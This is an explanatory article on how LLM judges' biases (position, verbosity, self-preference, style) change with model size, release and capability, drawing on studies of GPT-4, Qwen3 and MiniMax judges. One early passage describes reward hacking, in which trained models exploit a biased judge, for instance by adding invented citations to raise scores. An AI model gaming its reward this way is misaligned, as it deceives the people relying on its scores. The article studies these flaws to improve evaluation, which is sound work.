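# How biases change as AI judges get larger and more capable

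## Judge models and how their biases are measured

A judge model is a language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two answers, usually ones written by other language models. Developers use judges to rank chatbots on benchmarks, to label training data, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and the high-scoring ones become more likely. Human raters could do the same work, but they are slow and expensive, and simple programs can't check answers to the many questions that have no single right answer. But judges' verdicts depend partly on things unrelated to the answers' quality, such as which answer comes first in the prompt. Judge models have improved a great deal since 2023, and it is unclear whether these errors fade as judges improve or only change form.

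### Comparing two answers and scoring one

A judge that compares answers receives the question and both answers in one prompt. A minimal version could read:

> Here are a question and two answers. Question: which number is larger, 3.8 or 3.11? Answer A: 3.11. Answer B: 3.8. Decide which answer is better. Reply with A or B, or with C for a tie.

Prompts in real use are longer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early study of the method, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) told the judge to give a short explanation before its verdict and to weigh qualities such as accuracy, depth and creativity. They also told it to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, but the judges they tested still responded to order and length.

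A judge that scores sees only one answer and returns a number, from 1 to 10 in the scoring prompt of Zheng and colleagues. Scoring takes fewer calls than comparing answers in pairs, because ten chatbots make 45 possible pairs and each pair needs two calls to appear in both orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared only four summarising models on 200 articles, yet each judge had to deliver 2,400 verdicts. But scores can miss small differences between answers, and they are likely to change more than comparisons do when someone replaces the judge. In either format, the prompt can include a reference solution, which helps most where the judge might not know the right answer.

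The format also determines which biases can appear. Position bias of the kind discussed here requires a comparison, because a single answer has no order. Length and style can sway a score as easily as a choice between answers.

### When the verdict becomes the reward

On a benchmark, a biased judge ranks some models wrongly. In training, the damage can spread further because training keeps pushing the model towards whatever scores well. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research assistants, a judge grades a report from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and that grade, divided by four, goes directly into the reward. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar step in training a widely used family of open models, in which an older Qwen model scored answers against a reference.

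Suppose a judge used in training gives an extra point to any answer with a citation, real or invented. Training will then make invented citations more common. Researchers call the general pattern reward hacking, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed it in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* with judges that gave scores without reasoning first. As training went on, the trained models' scores from their own judge kept rising, while their scores from a stronger judge began to fall.

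A panel of judges can average out its members' individual quirks, but *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of training with such panels, warns that the biases they share survive and pass to the trained model. Judges also annotate data for new models, as *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) points out, so their biases can also pass to those models through the labels.

### What counts as a bias

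In this literature, a bias is a change in the judge's verdict caused by something that does not bear on quality. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) test for this in *Justice or Prejudice?*. They first get the judge's verdict, y = LLM(I, Q, R₁, R₂), where I is the instruction, Q the question, and R₁ and R₂ the answers. They then edit one answer or the instruction without changing the quality of the answers, and ask the judge again. If the new verdict differs from y, the judge has shown a bias.

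A single difference is weak evidence, though, because many judges sample their words at random and can contradict themselves on an identical prompt. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) therefore requires the scores to differ systematically. In *Judging the Judges*, an earlier paper with the same title as the one on panels, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) repeated the same prompts and checked how often each judge gave its most common verdict. One can attribute a changed verdict to the edit only if that share is high.

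Five biases matter most here. Position bias is a preference for an answer based on its position in the prompt. Length bias is a preference for longer (or shorter) answers that quality does not explain. Many papers call the preference for longer answers verbosity bias. Sensitivity to distraction is a tendency to change the verdict because of an irrelevant detail. In an example from Ye and colleagues, the detail is a remark that one of the answerers loves pasta. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also lists it under its older name, self-enhancement bias. Preference for impressive style means favoring eloquent answers over more accurate ones, which *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) traces to work on fluency.

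Some biases are easier to measure than others, and position bias is the easiest. If a judge changes its verdict on which of two answers is better when their order is swapped, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, because the order doesn't affect which answer is better. As Zarei and colleagues note, detecting this error doesn't require knowing the right verdict.

Length bias is harder to measure because a longer answer may contain more information. One approach is to pad an answer and see whether the judge rates it higher. The padding must preserve the answer's meaning but add enough length for a biased judge to respond to. Another approach is to correlate the difference in length between unedited answers with the judge's verdicts, but the correlation also reflects any real advantage in quality that the longer answers have.

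Self-preference is probably the hardest bias to measure, because a good model often writes the better answer and is then right to prefer it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several attempts to separate bias from correct judgment. The cleanest uses questions with checkable answers, where researchers can count harmful self-preference, meaning cases in which the judge chose its own wrong answer over a correct one.

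### Flip rate and net position bias

Position bias can refer to two different measures. The flip rate is the share of answer pairs for which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. Net position bias is how far the rate of choosing the first answer departs from one half when every pair is shown in both orders. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, write it as |P(A wins) − 0.5|, where A is the answer shown first.

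Suppose two judges each see 100 pairs of answers in both orders and never declare a tie. Each gives 200 verdicts and flips on 30 pairs. On the other 70 pairs, the same answer wins both times, once from the first slot and once from the second, so the first slot gets 70 wins. On each flipped pair, one slot wins both times.

| | All flips favour the first slot | Flips split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Flips that favour the first slot | 30 | 15 |
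| Flips that favour the second slot | 0 | 15 |
| First-slot wins on the 70 stable pairs | 70 | 70 |
| First-slot wins on the 30 flipped pairs | 60 | 30 |
| First-slot wins out of 200 verdicts | 130 | 100 |
| Flip rate | 30% | 30% |
| Net position bias | 0.15 | 0 |

If a share f₁ of all pairs flips towards the first slot and a share f₂ towards the second, the flip rate is f₁ + f₂ and the net bias is |f₁ − f₂| / 2. Without ties, the net bias can never be more than half the flip rate. Zarei and colleagues report f₁ and f₂ separately, as primacy and recency, which is the most informative choice because the flip rate and net bias can both be calculated from them.

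A judge with a net position bias of zero can still give inconsistent verdicts. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would, on average, have no net bias but change its verdict on half of all pairs when the order was swapped. In the small study *The Coin Flip Judge? (2026)*, GPT-4.1-mini had no significant overall lean to either slot, yet position had a significant effect on 24 of the 29 questions. The direction of the lean may also depend on the prompt. Zarei and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly favoured the first summary when the article stood above the summaries and the second when it stood below them, so averaging over both layouts would hide some of the bias.

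Ties complicate both the flip rate and the net bias. Suppose a judge calls 20 of 100 pairs a tie in both orders and picks the same winner both times on the other 80. It never flips, but the first slot wins only 80 of 200 verdicts, so the formula gives a net bias of 0.10 unless the ties are left out or split between the slots. Ties affect the flip rate when a judge picks a winner in one order and calls a tie in the other. Some studies count this as a flip and others do not, so flip rates from different papers are not always comparable.

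### Three meanings of "stronger"

Researchers call one judge stronger than another on at least three grounds.

Judge models differ in scale, generation and capability. Scale is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Generation is a model's place in a developer's sequence of releases. Capability is measured performance, either at solving tasks or at judging answers correctly. The three often rise together, but a new small model can outperform an old large one.

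Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, separated the first two by testing Qwen3 models of four sizes and four successive releases from the Chinese developer MiniMax. They call the Qwen3 series "closer to a parameter sweep" because models of different sizes within one family share a developer, a design and most of their training data. They decline to treat the MiniMax series as a controlled experiment because a later release may differ from its predecessor in data, training method and size at once, and the developer may not disclose which of these changed.

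Even the comparison by size is not fully controlled. The Qwen Team trained all sizes of Qwen3 on the same broad body of text, but finished their training in different ways. It used distillation for the models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, training them on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models, including the 32-billion model. A difference between the 4- and 14-billion judges is therefore fairly good evidence about size, but a difference between the 14- and 32-billion judges could also come from the change in training method.

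Researchers can't set a model's capability directly, so they measure it and look for a correlation with bias. The result depends on which benchmark they use. In the study by Norman and colleagues, one model ranked fifth of 21 judges on one benchmark and near the bottom on another.

Part of the link between accurate judging and low position bias also follows from how the two are calculated. If one answer in each pair is known to be right, every flip produces exactly one wrong verdict. A judge that flips on 30 of 100 pairs gets at least 30 of its 200 verdicts wrong, so its accuracy over both orders cannot exceed 85%. A separate measure of how well the judge solves tasks avoids this problem.

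### The trade hypothesis

The hypothesis to be tested is that stronger judges have fewer crude biases but more subtle ones. A crude bias is a tendency to be influenced by features a judge can detect without understanding the answers, such as their order or length. A subtle bias involves features that take more skill to detect, such as a familiar writing style or an air of expertise. The hypothesis is plausible because a model that reads well enough to ignore the order of two answers may also read well enough to be swayed by their style or apparent expertise.

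A trade requires one bias to fall and another to rise across the same judges, with answer quality held fixed. Suppose a small judge flips on 30% of pairs and picks the more ornate of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If a larger judge flips on 10% and picks the ornate answer 55% of the time, both biases have shrunk, so there is no trade, even though style is now the more noticeable problem. If the larger judge instead picked the ornate answer 70% of the time, there would be a trade. The main rival to the trade hypothesis is Yang and colleagues' simpler reading of their own results, that stronger judges are "less biased, not unbiased".

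Measuring different biases on the same judges prevents the easiest mistake, which is to infer a trend from falling position bias in one paper and strong self-preference in another. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) has roughly the right design because it measures twelve biases on one set of judges.

Comparisons between judges need to hold answer quality fixed, because judges make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. Shi and colleagues found that position bias depends strongly on this quality gap, so a judge can seem less biased only because it was given easier pairs. Giving every judge the same pairs solves this problem when measuring biases related to order, length and style. It doesn't work for self-preference, because each judge must see its own answers, and a stronger model's answers are usually better. A stronger judge would therefore choose its own answers more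 often even if it had no bias. Position bias can also mask self-preference, so if position bias shrinks, self-preference may seem to grow when it has only become easier to detect.

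## GPT-4 against older judges in 2023

By spring 2023 developers were already using GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, to grade other chatbots. Two groups tested how reliable it was as a judge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, examined only the effect of answer order. A few weeks later, Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 each for order, length and self-preference biases. GPT-4 did far better than the other two on order and length but not clearly better on self-preference, which raised the question of whether that bias follows a different trend.

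Their questions came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, maths and coding. To compare the AI judges with human judges, they recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes.

### Swapping two answers from the same model

For the order test, Zheng and colleagues called GPT-3.5 twice on the first turn of each question, which gave 80 pairs of very similar answers. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The researchers also tested four variations of the prompt. The first renamed the assistants, to separate a preference for the first slot from a preference for the name "Assistant A". The second asked for two scores instead of a winner. The third was shorter and left out the request for an explanation and the warning against position bias. The fourth added three examples of good judgments.

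| Share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders | Claude-v1 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 23.8% | 46.2% | 65.0% |
| Assistants renamed | 56.2% | 51.2% | 66.2% |
| Two scores instead of a winner | 20.0% | 55.0% | 51.2% |
| Short prompt | 22.5% | 38.8% | 62.5% |
| Default prompt with three examples | 63.7% | 55.0% | 77.5% |

GPT-4 was the most consistent judge under four of the five prompts. Under the default prompt, it favoured the first slot on 30% of pairs and the second on 5%. GPT-3.5 favoured the first slot on 50% and Claude-v1 on 75%, and both almost never favoured the second. With 80 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about five points. GPT-4's 19-point lead in consistency over GPT-3.5 under the default prompt is therefore unlikely to be chance, but GPT-3.5's lead under the scoring prompt is a difference of three pairs and could easily be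 chance.

Changing the prompt affected the results about as much as changing the judge. Renaming the assistants more than doubled Claude-v1's consistency and reversed its bias, so that it favoured the second answer more often than the first. Much of its apparent position bias was probably a preference for the name "Assistant A". With three examples in the prompt, Claude-v1 was almost as consistent as GPT-4 was without examples.

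Claude-v1's results also suggest that consistency doesn't simply rise with capability. Under the default prompt it was only half as consistent as GPT-3.5, though it scored higher on two measures of capability. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) rated Claude-v1 at 1178 based on users' votes on its Chatbot Arena site, against 1130 for GPT-3.5 and 1227 for GPT-4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Claude-v1 scored 75.6, GPT-3.5 70.0 and GPT-4 86.4.

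Training for the task can also make a weak model consistent. Vicuna-13B, an open model that scored 52.1 on MMLU, gave the same verdict in both orders on only 15% of pairs, partly because it often ignored the required output format. Zheng and colleagues then trained it on 20,000 human votes to classify each pair as a win for one side or a tie. Its consistency rose to 65%, the same as GPT-4's under the default prompt. This is fairly strong evidence that a judge can have low position bias without much general capability.

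GPT-4's main advantage was that it reached a stable verdict more often. Zheng and colleagues ran the three judges on about 3,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the two answers were swapped. When both the judge and the human voter picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the human 87% of the time, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. But there were 1,944 such cases for GPT-4, compared with 1,475 for Claude-v1 and 1,567 for GPT-3.5.

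### Padded lists

To test length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They asked GPT-4 to reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded items in front of the originals, so five items became ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on two. All three judges declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so the weaker judges could recognise an exact copy but usually missed a reworded repeat. In one example, the original answer listed the two processes by which cells turn genes into proteins, and the padded version stretched the list to four items by rewording both. GPT-3.5 rated the padded version as more detailed and accurate, while GPT-4 identified the redundancy and chose the shorter answer.

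The gap is too large to be an accident of a small sample, but the test covers only answers lengthened by repetition, which a careful reader can spot and has good reason to mark down. In ordinary use, answers are more often long because they include relevant but unnecessary points, and a judge that rejects repetition might still reward those. Position may also have made the weaker judges look worse, since the padded answer comes first in the published example, and both of them favoured the first position.

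### Own answers and human votes

In the third test, Zheng and colleagues compared how often six models won on the MT-Bench questions under each judge and under the human voters, leaving out ties. The six were the three judges and three open models (Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B). If a judge gives its own answers a higher win rate than humans do, it may be favouring itself.

GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than the human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Self-preference therefore neither rose nor fell consistently with capability, since GPT-4, the strongest judge, favoured itself more than GPT-3.5 did but less than Claude-v1 did.

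Zheng and colleagues declined to conclude that any of the judges was biased towards its own answers, because they had little data, the differences were small, and the judges favoured some other models' answers too. They also hadn't controlled for quality. That would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, and they saw no easy way to do it.

Human votes are also an imperfect standard of quality, so a judge that catches errors the voters missed will produce different win rates without being biased. Claude-v1's figure is less certain because it flipped so often that fewer of its verdicts could be counted. On the first turn of MT-Bench, Claude-v1 and a human voter both picked a winner in 648 comparisons, compared with 859 for GPT-4 and a human voter.

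### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

Three judges are too few to show how bias varies with capability. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi and colleagues tested position bias in 15 judges with more than 150,000 evaluations. The published version dates from December 2025, but all 15 models had come out by the end of 2024. On MT-Bench, the judges compared answers from 30 models with Vicuna-13B's. On DevBench, a benchmark of software design, they compared answers from ten models with human answers.

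The study used three measures. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, or one minus the flip rate. Preference fairness runs from −1, when every pair flips towards the first slot, to 1, when every pair flips towards the second. Repetition stability is the share of repeated runs that give a judge's most common verdict. It was above 0.85 for most judges, so their flips were not just noise.

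The formula for preference fairness looks more complicated than it is. Suppose p pairs flip towards the first slot and r towards the second. The raw score multiplies each count by its share of all flips and takes the difference:

r × r/(p + r) − p × p/(p + r) = r − p

Rescaling to the range from −1 to 1 amounts to dividing by the number of pairs. This gives f₂ − f₁ in the earlier notation, so without ties its size is twice the net position bias.

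| Position consistency | MT-Bench | DevBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Claude-3-Sonnet | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Claude-3-Opus | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.80 | 0.89 |

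In each of these three families, the weakest model was the least consistent on both benchmarks. Among the other models, newer or larger ones were not always more consistent. GPT-4 was more consistent than its successors GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama was more consistent than an earlier one almost six times its size. GPT-3.5-Turbo was as consistent as the far more capable Claude-3-Opus on MT-Bench and more consistent on DevBench.

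The best evidence about scale comes from two extra judges, both from the Qwen2.5 family. On MT-Bench, consistency rose from 0.55 with the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.77 with the 72-billion-parameter model, and on DevBench it rose from 0.54 to 0.81. These increases are large, but two sizes aren't enough to establish the shape of a trend.

A judge's position bias on one benchmark may be a poor guide to its bias on another. Llama-4-Scout, also among the extra judges, had a consistency of 0.79 on MT-Bench but 0.12 on DevBench, where it nearly always chose the answer in the second slot. The format also matters, since choosing among three answers is harder and showed a difference in ability that was much less visible with pairs. When four of the judges had to pick the best of three answers on MT-Bench, GPT-4o's consistency fell from 0.76 to 0.68, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 0.70 to 0.34.

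### The quality gap

In an early study, Wang and colleagues showed that judges flip more often when the answers are closely matched. They used 80 questions and two judges, GPT-4 and ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5). When the answers came from Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, GPT-4 flipped on 46.3% of pairs and ChatGPT on 82.5%. When Alpaca-13B, a much weaker model, replaced ChatGPT as the source of the second answer, the rates fell to 5.0% and 52.5%. Order affected GPT-4 less than ChatGPT in both comparisons, but GPT-4 flipped nearly as often on the closely matched pairs as ChatGPT did on the unevenly matched ones.

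Zheng and colleagues saw the same pattern with GPT-4 as the judge. Its verdict stayed the same on 67.5% of pairs when GPT-3.5's answers were compared with Claude-v1's, on 73.8% with Vicuna-13B's, and on 98.8% with those of LLaMA-13B, which was not trained as a chatbot.

Shi and colleagues extended the finding to all their judges, but part of their result follows from how they defined the quality gap. They counted a flip as half a win for each side, calculated each model's win rate w, and took the gap to be |w − 0.5|. Flips therefore pull w towards one half, so consistency can't be lower than twice the gap. For example, if a model has a win rate of 0.9, the gap is 0.4, and the judge must have been consistent on at least 80% of that model's pairs. The two 2023 studies are better evidence because they compared models that clearly differed in quality on other grounds.

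With that caveat, the regressions in *Judging the Judges* suggest how much the choice of pairs matters. On MT-Bench, leaving out either the quality gap between the two answers or the identity of the judge increased the unexplained variation in consistency by 25%. On DevBench, leaving out the judge's identity increased it by about 150%, compared with 24% for the quality gap.

GPT-4's consistency was 65% in the 2023 test and 82% in the later one. The quality gap between answers probably also explains most of this difference, because one model wrote both answers in the 2023 test, while many of the 30 models in the later test were much weaker or stronger than Vicuna-13B.

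Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Zheng and colleagues found 36% consistency on humanities questions and 86% on maths and coding. Yet in a separate test on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 verdicts, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked directly. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with reference labels. The judges matched the labels only 60–69% of the time on pairs where they did not flip, and 47–51% of the time, close to chance, on pairs where they did.

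### What the evidence supported by the end of 2024

By the end of 2024 there was good evidence that answer order affected the weakest judges more than the strongest when both saw the same pairs. Norman and colleagues later found that frontier and reasoning models also had less position bias, though they still had some. The evidence on length bias was weaker because it came largely from 23 padded answers.

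Researchers could not yet say whether size, data or training caused the improvement, and developers kept the sizes of most of these models secret. Consistency also did not seem to be a single trait that rises with capability. *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (Lee, Hong and Thorne, 2024) tested whether judges gave the same score when sampled repeatedly and when the scoring scale changed. It found that strong proprietary models were not necessarily consistent.

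The evidence on self-preference was the least settled. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found a stronger self-preference in GPT-4 than in the other models it tested, which fits the trade hypothesis. But it also used human verdicts as the standard of quality, and only later studies measured self-preference on questions with known answers. Among the three judges of 2023, GPT-4 was less swayed by order and padding than GPT-3.5 but seemed to favour itself more, as the hypothesis predicts. It did better than Claude-v1 on all three biases, which contradicts the hypothesis.

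## Qwen3 judges at four sizes and MiniMax judges over four releases

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), Yang and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of size from the effects of other changes. Their Qwen3 judges had 1.7 billion (1.7B), 4B, 14B and 32B parameters, and their MiniMax judges were the releases M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7.

### Easy and hard pairs

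Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on four datasets of labelled judgments, including the PandaLM test set, technical questions from the Judge's Verdict benchmark, and LLMBar. Judges face very different tasks in these three datasets.

In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) collected answers from five models of about 7 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data. Three people labelled each pair of answers. The researchers then dropped the pairs on which the labellers disagreed most, which left about 1,000 of the 2,500. In most of the remaining pairs, people can readily see a difference between the answers.

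In the second, a judge scores one answer against a reference solution and gives it no credit, partial credit or full credit. The reference supplies much of the knowledge that a small judge lacks. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 judges this way and found that size alone did not determine quality. A 4B Qwen3 model's scores correlated with human scores as strongly as GPT-4o's did (0.818 for both).

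LLMBar is much harder. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built it from 419 pairs in which only one answer follows the instruction. They edited 100 pairs from existing collections until one answer was objectively better. In the other 319, the answer that misses the instruction often looks better. For the largest group of these, they found a second instruction that resembled the original but required a different answer. They then paired a weak model's answer to the original instruction with a stronger model's or a person's answer to the second.

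For example, one instruction is to find the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The right answer is just "96", while the wrong one clearly explains the general formula but never gives the number.

Zeng and colleagues also discarded these candidate pairs when ChatGPT judged them correctly in most of eight attempts. A judge that favours polish and detail gets fewer than half of such pairs right, which is worse than guessing. With a plain prompt, ChatGPT was right on 79% of the 100 ordinary pairs and 32% of the adversarial ones, while GPT-4 was right on 94% and 73%. Two experts who labelled a sample of 80 pairs agreed on 94% of them, so the pairs are not ambiguous to people.

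### Accuracy by size

On LLMBar, the Qwen3 judges' accuracy rose from 0.463 at 1.7B to 0.678 at 32B. On PandaLM it fell from 0.779 to 0.769, which could easily be chance. A developer who tested only on PandaLM would conclude that a judge almost 20 times larger was no better. PandaLM probably shows no gain because a 1.7B model can already see most of the differences that survived the benchmark's filtering, and the remaining errors concern matters of taste, such as conciseness and formality.

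Accuracy on LLMBar rose by 21 points as the judges got larger. It should have fallen if larger judges were more easily swayed by how good an answer looks, so this counts against the trade hypothesis, at least for answers that look good but do the wrong task. The result is weaker evidence about pairs in which both answers do the task and differ only in style.

Yang and colleagues then used McNemar's test to check each step between neighbouring models. The test looks only at pairs that one judge got right and the other got wrong, and checks whether they favour one judge by more than chance would explain. Because there were 18 comparisons, they applied Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/18, or about 0.003, to be significant. Only the step from 1.7B to 4B was significant, and only on two datasets.

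The larger Qwen3 judges may still have been better than the 4B one, because the test would probably miss a real improvement of three or four percentage points. If two judges differed in correctness on 84 of LLMBar's 419 pairs, one would have to be right on about 57 of the 84 and the other on 27 to pass the corrected threshold, a gap of seven percentage points.

Distillation may also have made the two largest judges, 14B and 32B, more alike than their difference in size would suggest. In the last stage of distillation, the Qwen Team trained the smaller models, including the 14B, to match the word probabilities of either the 32B or the 235B model. The 14B model may therefore have learned some of the 32B model's verdicts along with its skills.

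### Accuracy by release

None of the changes from one MiniMax release to the next was significant. MiniMax's report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), suggests why. M2 uses only 9.8 billion of its 229.9 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and M2.7 still uses about 10 billion. The later stages of training changed most, and MiniMax aimed them at agents that write software, search the web and produce office documents. Better performance on those tasks need not make a model a better judge.

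Yang and colleagues accessed the models through MiniMax's online service and could not hold the exact weights fixed, which is one more reason not to treat the releases as a controlled series.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) kept each model version's weights fixed and had neighbouring versions of three open models score the same set of about 300 research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, but better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed when it replaced version 3.1. It could still list the flaws in a proposal, and it scored code reviews normally. These judges gave scores, so the Mistral result is not evidence about position bias, but it shows that a newer release can be much worse at a particular judging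 task.

### Flips and padding

Yang and colleagues measured two biases on a single dataset. Qwen3-1.7B had a flip rate of 0.320, and the four MiniMax judges had rates between 0.117 and 0.147. Sensitivity to padding fell from 0.547 to about 0.13 over the same range of judges. Both biases shrank a great deal but didn't disappear, and padding sensitivity shrank more.

Qwen3-1.7B and MiniMax differ in family, size and training, so comparing them can't separate the effects of each. *Will the Judge Flip?* offers a partial check within one family, because three of its four judges were Qwen3 models. It used MT-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is known to be correct.

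| Flip rate | JudgeBench (534 pairs) | MT-Bench (1,802 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.504 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.315 | 0.172 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.373 | 0.173 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.403 | 0.192 |

On both benchmarks, the flip rate fell sharply from 1.7B to 4B but did not fall further from 4B to 8B. All three Qwen3 models had the same kind of distillation, so this is fairly good evidence that size matters more at the bottom of this range than above it. Formatting problems do not explain the drop, since the 1.7B model gave usable verdicts on 579 of 620 JudgeBench pairs and the 8B model on 590. The study has no judge larger than 8B, so it cannot show whether the flip rate falls again between 8B and 32B.

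The choice of pairs affected flip rates about as much as the choice of judge. Qwen3-8B flipped on JudgeBench about as often as Qwen3-1.7B did on MT-Bench. Flip rates from one dataset, like those of Yang and colleagues, are therefore better for ranking judges than for predicting how often a judge will flip on other datasets.

### How much of the correlation is arithmetic

Across their eight judges, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and flip rate, so the more accurate judges tended to show less position bias. But the two measures are not independent, because every flip produces exactly one wrong verdict.

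Let f be a judge's flip rate and s its accuracy on the pairs where it does not flip. If one answer in each pair is right and the judge never declares a tie, its accuracy over both orders is

A = (1 − f) × s + f/2

Since s cannot exceed 1, A cannot exceed 1 − f/2. This limit is 0.84 for a judge with a flip rate f of 0.32, and between 0.93 and 0.94 for the MiniMax judges. The same limit holds on average if a study shows each pair in only one order but randomizes the position of the right answer.

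The formula can also be written as A = s − f × (s − ½). If eight judges had the same s, above one half, and differed only in flip rate, their accuracy and flip rate would correlate at exactly −1. A correlation close to −1 is therefore partly to be expected from how the two numbers are calculated.

The correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy a lower flip rate adds. Cutting the flip rate from 0.32 to 0.12 adds three percentage points of accuracy when s is 0.65, roughly the value for the small judges in *Will the Judge Flip?*, and eight points when s is 0.9.

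Results from Zeng and colleagues show how loose the link can be on LLMBar. They report accuracy over both orders and the share of pairs with the same verdict in both, from which f, the ceiling and s follow. (Each figure is an average over LLMBar's five groups of pairs.)

| Judge on LLMBar | Accuracy | Flip rate | Ceiling | Accuracy on stable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 80% | 12% | 94% | 84% |
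| ChatGPT, reasoning first | 41% | 45% | 78% | 34% |
| ChatGPT, reconciling its two verdicts | 42% | 18% | 91% | 40% |
| SteamSHP | 38% | 10% | 95% | 36% |

SteamSHP, a small model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, flipped slightly less often than GPT-4 but was right less than half as often, because it often chose the wrong answer in both orders. In the third row, ChatGPT judged each pair in both orders and, when its verdicts conflicted, reviewed its two explanations and chose again. This removed more than half of the flips and raised accuracy by about one point. A flipped pair already counts as half right, so resolving it raises accuracy only if the judge chooses the right answer more than half the time.

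The same reasoning shows that fewer flips cannot explain Qwen3's improvement on LLMBar. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy of 0.463 is below one half, so its s must be too, and removing flips without changing s would lower its accuracy. The larger judges must have got more of their stable verdicts right. So there is probably a real link between ability and low position bias, but the correlation of −0.957 overstates the evidence for it. A fairer test would correlate the flip rate with s, or with a separate measure of how well each model solves problems.

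Eight judges is also a small sample. The 95% confidence interval would be about −0.77 to −0.99 if the judges were independent, but they aren't, because they come from only two families. The four MiniMax judges have nearly the same flip rate, so the slope depends mostly on the Qwen3 judges. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges from more developers.

### Why repeated votes do not remove a bias

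A cheap alternative to a stronger judge is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. Yang and colleagues also tested this, and measured the correlation between errors in repeated votes. A correlation of 0 would mean that the errors are unrelated, and 1 that the votes are always wrong together. The correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges.

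Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula to turn such a correlation into a number of independent votes. If n votes are equally variable and each two of them have errors that correlate at ρ, their average is as variable as the average of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. For Qwen3, any number of repeated votes is therefore worth at most 1.03 to 1.06 independent ones, and for MiniMax at most 1.4 to 1.5.

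Averaging removes only the part of an error that varies from call to call. A judge that picks an answer because it comes first will tend to pick it again when given the same prompt. *Will the Judge Flip?* repeated 100 prompts with the randomness in word choice switched off, and no verdicts changed. Swapping the order of the answers in the same 100 pairs changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge can reproduce its verdicts almost perfectly and still have severe position bias.

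Showing the judge each pair in both orders cancels the effect of position, since a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first will give each answer one vote. The developer learns from this tie that the judge is unreliable on that pair, but not which answer is better. Swapping the order doesn't correct for padding, because the longer answer is longer in either order.

The lower correlation of the MiniMax judges means that more of their errors were random, so it isn't a sign that they are less biased. How much a judge's verdicts vary between identical calls does not seem to follow capability in any simple way. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), repeating a call changed 0.13–0.24% of verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5, but 5–10% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the larger model of the same generation.

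Using different models as judges helps more, but not as much as the number of models suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges correlated at 0.39 on average, making the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on the same 5% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

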